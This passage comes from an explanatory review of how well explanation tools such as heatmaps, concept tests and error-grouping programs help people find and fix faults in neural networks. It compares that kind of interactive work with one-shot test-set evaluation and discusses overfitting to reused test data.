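Without explanations, uninformed participants rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. With any of the three explanations, their median rating of the faulty model fell from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they had become doubtful without rejecting the model. Influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model by the same amount, which suggests that the images made people more cautious in general and didn't help them tell the two models apart.

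Only TCAV combined with a warning brought the median down to 2. Since TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has already defined, this suggests that it helps people confirm a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown. That's slightly too strong, because SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower ratings of only the faulty model, though such a vague doubt isn't enough for someone who has to approve or reject a medical classifier.

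The paper also compares heatmaps directly, without participants. For one test, the researchers trained a network on hand X-rays in which a hospital tag marked the pre-puberty class, one of five age groups. When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for a network that did not rely on it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it.

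*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing explanation methods and disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But an explanation can contain the evidence and still fail to help, as it did for the quality testers who hesitated after seeing the heatmaps.

### Trust in a clear picture

Some people fail to act on a display because they trust it, or the model behind it, too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had one of two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to the predictions.

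The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had carelessly filled in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the chart. Four people found it suspicious. One of those who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even with that lenient scoring, the average overstates how well participants did, because most of the credit came from two general questions about whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work and whether 20 wrong predictions were enough to tell how to improve it. Each participant found only about one of the four problems in the data itself. They still rated their understanding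 of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with scrambled labels that made the least important inputs appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it ready.

Both parts of Kaur and colleagues' study used simpler models that work on tables of numbers, not neural networks. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer problems without the charts. It does show that a clear chart can make people comfortable with something they ought to investigate.

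*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that includes the missing comparison, although participants predicted an image classifier's decisions rather than looking for faults. The experiment compared people who learned about the classifier from pictures alone, from pictures with real explanations, and from pictures with maps that only marked eye-catching areas. It showed that a bad display can be worse than none, because people who had studied the uninformative maps predicted the classifier's decisions less well than those who had seen no maps.

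*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with written explanations in an experiment where people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They rated the model's reasoning traces as the least helpful type of explanation, and explanations generated afterwards, independently of how the model had reached its answer, as the most helpful. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers.

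The finding should worry anyone who relies on written reports about a model, although judging an answer is different from finding a fault inside a network. ELIA's users read a language model's account of each chart, and Silico's users read reports by agents. These texts can be fluent even when the analysis behind them is wrong.

### Testing what people conclude

Most studies of this kind measure whether people notice a planted fault or like the tool. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) instead asked people to say where a network goes wrong, then checked whether they were right. The network recognized everyday objects in photographs and had no planted faults.

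The 15 participants, all computer science students with some background in machine learning, examined sets of 20 photographs. Two programs, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, made some of the sets by grouping similar photographs that the network often got wrong. The other sets were random selections of errors. Participants didn't know which kind they were seeing. For each set, they described a group on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

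The researchers then looked for further photographs that matched the description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on the described group.

A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 0.2. Suppose a network finds broccoli in 70% of all the photographs that contain it. The description "broccoli on pizza" would be correct if the network found the broccoli in fewer than half of the photographs that show it on pizza.

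Participants wrote 180 descriptions, of which 136 had enough matching photographs to be checked. When participants worked from random errors, 35% of their descriptions were correct, compared with 49% with PLANESPOT and 73% with DOMINO. Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a tool can help people form correct ideas about a network's weaknesses, although more than a quarter of the ideas formed with DOMINO were still wrong.

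People couldn't tell correct descriptions from incorrect ones by how well they matched the photographs. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average of 61% for the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors, and so may select the failures within a group on which the network does no worse than usual.

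Suppose a network detects skis in 70% of photographs, including 70% of those taken in fog. A hundred foggy photographs would then include 30 failures. If a program displays 20 of these photographs and 16 are failures, users will notice the fog and probably blame it. Looking at the other 80 would correct the mistake, and several participants said they would have liked to see more images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should search for examples that contradict the user's idea.

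Three people examined each set. All three described the same group for only a quarter of the sets from the two programs, and for 30% they gave three different descriptions. A team could use this disagreement by testing all the suggestions, but a developer working alone would see only one.

The researchers couldn't check 44 of the descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Some of the groups described may be rare. Another limit, then, is that a person may have a correct idea about a rare group but be unable to confirm it without collecting more data.

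### What better studies would compare

These studies leave large gaps. The participants were often students or worked on unfamiliar problems for an hour or less. In contrast, the expert who used CNNVis on his stuck training run knew his own network well. Most studies tested heatmaps or charts rather than full staged systems. Even CheckList's user study, which had a comparison group, measured how many bugs people found, not whether they could repair them.

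*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of models with verified, planted faults for comparing explanations. It also pointed out that evaluations had mostly ignored how quickly people find a fault. Speed matters because a person can examine only a small part of the data, so the examples a tool chooses may determine whether the person finds the fault.

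Studies of people repairing networks are still small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as irrelevant in models that classify pictures using human-readable concepts. FIND's crowd workers had judged word clouds in a similar way.

A direct comparison of staged workflows and one-shot evaluation could follow the same plan as a controlled test of iNNspector, with half the teams using an interactive tool and half working without one. To make it fair, the teams without the tool should be able to request scores on any group of examples and write ordinary scripts. Researchers should count new errors as well as corrected ones. Some networks should have no planted fault, because otherwise a tool that makes people suspicious of everything would look good.

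### What practitioners do now

Interviews suggest that many developers use neither a staged tool nor a single score. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports preliminary findings from interviews with four people who maintain such networks. Zohra and Johnson received 228 survey replies, discarded the invalid ones and selected people who described their debugging in detail. All four interviewees were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience.

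They used commercial services that record and chart training runs, along with print statements, logs and small tests. One had written scripts that list the details of every failure in a table. Another preferred to ask ChatGPT for debugging code and refine it through further requests. Many of their problems came from the data, such as an array with the wrong shape, and they often checked for this by hand.

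One interviewee noticed that a model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, found additional datasets with many such names, and retrained the model. This is staged work in the sense of the table above, because the interviewee found a fault, made a change aimed at it and trained again. Doing so required only the model's results on those names, not a view of the network's neurons.

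The interviewees had mixed feelings about more elaborate tools. One wanted a program that would recommend a remedy when the test loss kept rising, which is close to what explAIner's Refinement tab offered. Others doubted that one tool could handle testing, debugging and repair. One of them argued that the more an integrated tool does, the more assumptions it depends on, and the sooner one of those assumptions will fail. The same person found CheckList's documentation full of jargon. The interviewees generally preferred separate tools that they could fit into their own way of working.

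Four people can't show how common these habits are, but earlier interviews suggest similar ones. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before designing their interface. None used the automatic debugging methods that researchers had published, and most didn't check their ideas about a fault. For developers like these, a shared workspace such as iNNspector would have to compete with a short script they already understand.

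### What a fixed test does better

Once the examples in a fixed test have labels, a program can score a new version of the network in seconds or minutes without a person. Balayn and colleagues needed an hour of each practitioner's time for a single network with ten classes. A company that trains a new version every day could not repeat that for each one.

One-shot evaluation is also repeatable. Two people who run the same network on the same examples get the same accuracy, apart from small technical differences. By contrast, when Johnson and colleagues showed three people the same 20 photographs, the three usually gave at least two different accounts of what was wrong.

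Scores also allow fair comparisons between models. You et al. could rank 16 repair methods because all were evaluated on the same test images. Counts of faults found by people don't allow this. If an analyst spends a week on one network and an hour on another, the first will probably appear to have more faults, even if it is the better network.

A number is also harder to rationalize than a chart. In the census study, people found reasons why a strange chart made sense, and some told the researchers how they would use the charts to persuade a customer. A team that chooses its test and passing mark in advance cannot easily explain away a failure. A poorly chosen test can still hide a fault, but other people can inspect and criticize the choice.

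Broad tests can also catch damage that people miss when they check only the fault they set out to repair. For example, MMLU, a general benchmark, showed a two-point fall in knowledge after Goodfire's training against hallucinations.

### Finding a fault by testing groups separately

A team can see much of what a single total hides by scoring different groups of examples separately. This is still one-shot evaluation and needs no interactive tool. In the cow and camel example, separate scores for animals on usual and unusual ground would have exposed the shortcut immediately.

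*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes an even simpler test. The researchers trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, then tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. The network classified 97% of these according to the background. This shows that the background alone is enough for the network to choose a class, which no heatmap can prove.

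Adebayo and colleagues used a similar test in 2022 to make sure that their faulty networks really were faulty. They took images that a network did not assign to a certain class, added the tag or other cue, and calculated

score = images that now switch to that class / all images tested.

A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. A hospital could apply the same test to a purchased classifier without seeing its weights.

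Tests like these can replace an interactive tool if somebody already suspects the cue, the team has or can make examples in which the cue and the correct label disagree, and the fault changes the network's answers on those examples. The team can make such examples by, for instance, pasting in a tag or filling in a template.

Some of the earlier cases did not meet these conditions. Nobody suspected the blue borders around the aeroplanes until SpRAy grouped the heatmaps. The training biographies for SHIFT contained no female professors or male nurses, so the developer would have had to find or write some. In the stuck training run, the network's poor performance was already obvious, but accuracy scores for separate groups would not have explained it.

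Each group also needs enough examples for a reliable estimate of accuracy. If a network is right on 80% of a group, a sample of 200 examples gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a large fault or a successful repair. If the group makes up only 5% of the data, a team sampling at random needs to draw about 4,000 examples to get 200 from the group.

Testing a network on many groups can produce false alarms. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 100 groups, and an analyst tests it on 50 examples from each. The lowest group score will usually be 80% or less by chance. An analyst who sees only that group might invent a convincing reason for its low score. Testing the network on new examples from the same group would show whether the low score was due to chance.

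### Twenty refinements and one test set

The same effect can make a useless refinement look successful. Suppose a team produces 20 refined versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on 500 test examples. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of examples, the standard error of one score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the scores will fall between 87% and 93%. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 92.5%.

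The team would choose that version and report a gain of 2.5 points over a network whose true score was 90%. The gain would disappear on new examples. The mistake is to use the same score to choose a version and to report how good it is, even though all 20 scores are honest measurements.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. Twenty versions of one network tend to fail on many of the same examples, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less by chance. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best would exceed the average of the 20 by about 1.25 points instead of 2.5. This would still be larger than some reported gains from real repairs, such as the 0.3-point improvement for ResNet-18 and the plasters.

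Staged work can do more harm to a test set than picking the best of 20, because people look at the individual mistakes. A network with 90% accuracy gets 50 of the 500 examples wrong. If a developer studies those 50 and finds changes that correct 20 of them by fitting their peculiarities, the score rises to 94%, though the true accuracy may not have changed. This kind of overfitting becomes easier as tools get better at showing individual failures.

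One-shot evaluation avoids this problem only if the team evaluates once. A team that tries 20 settings on the same test examples has the problem in the calculation above, even if it never looks inside its network. Interactive tools worsen the problem by encouraging more changes and giving the user more information about the examples.

A staged workflow therefore needs fresh held-out data for its final check. The developer can inspect one set of examples as closely as she likes to find faults, and use another to choose between repairs. For the final test, You and colleagues kept a further set, Ribeiro and Lundberg labelled new data, and Chen and colleagues added an automated audit.

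In the example, the chosen version would on average get its true score of 90% on 500 new examples, with the usual error of 1.3 points either way. The team should score the original network on the same 500, since they may happen to be slightly easier or harder than the old ones.

The final test data should contain enough cases that would reveal the fault, as well as ordinary cases that could reveal side effects. The team should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance on the ordinary cases it will accept. If the repaired network fails and the developer studies the failures to learn why, those examples can help with the next repair but can no longer test it.
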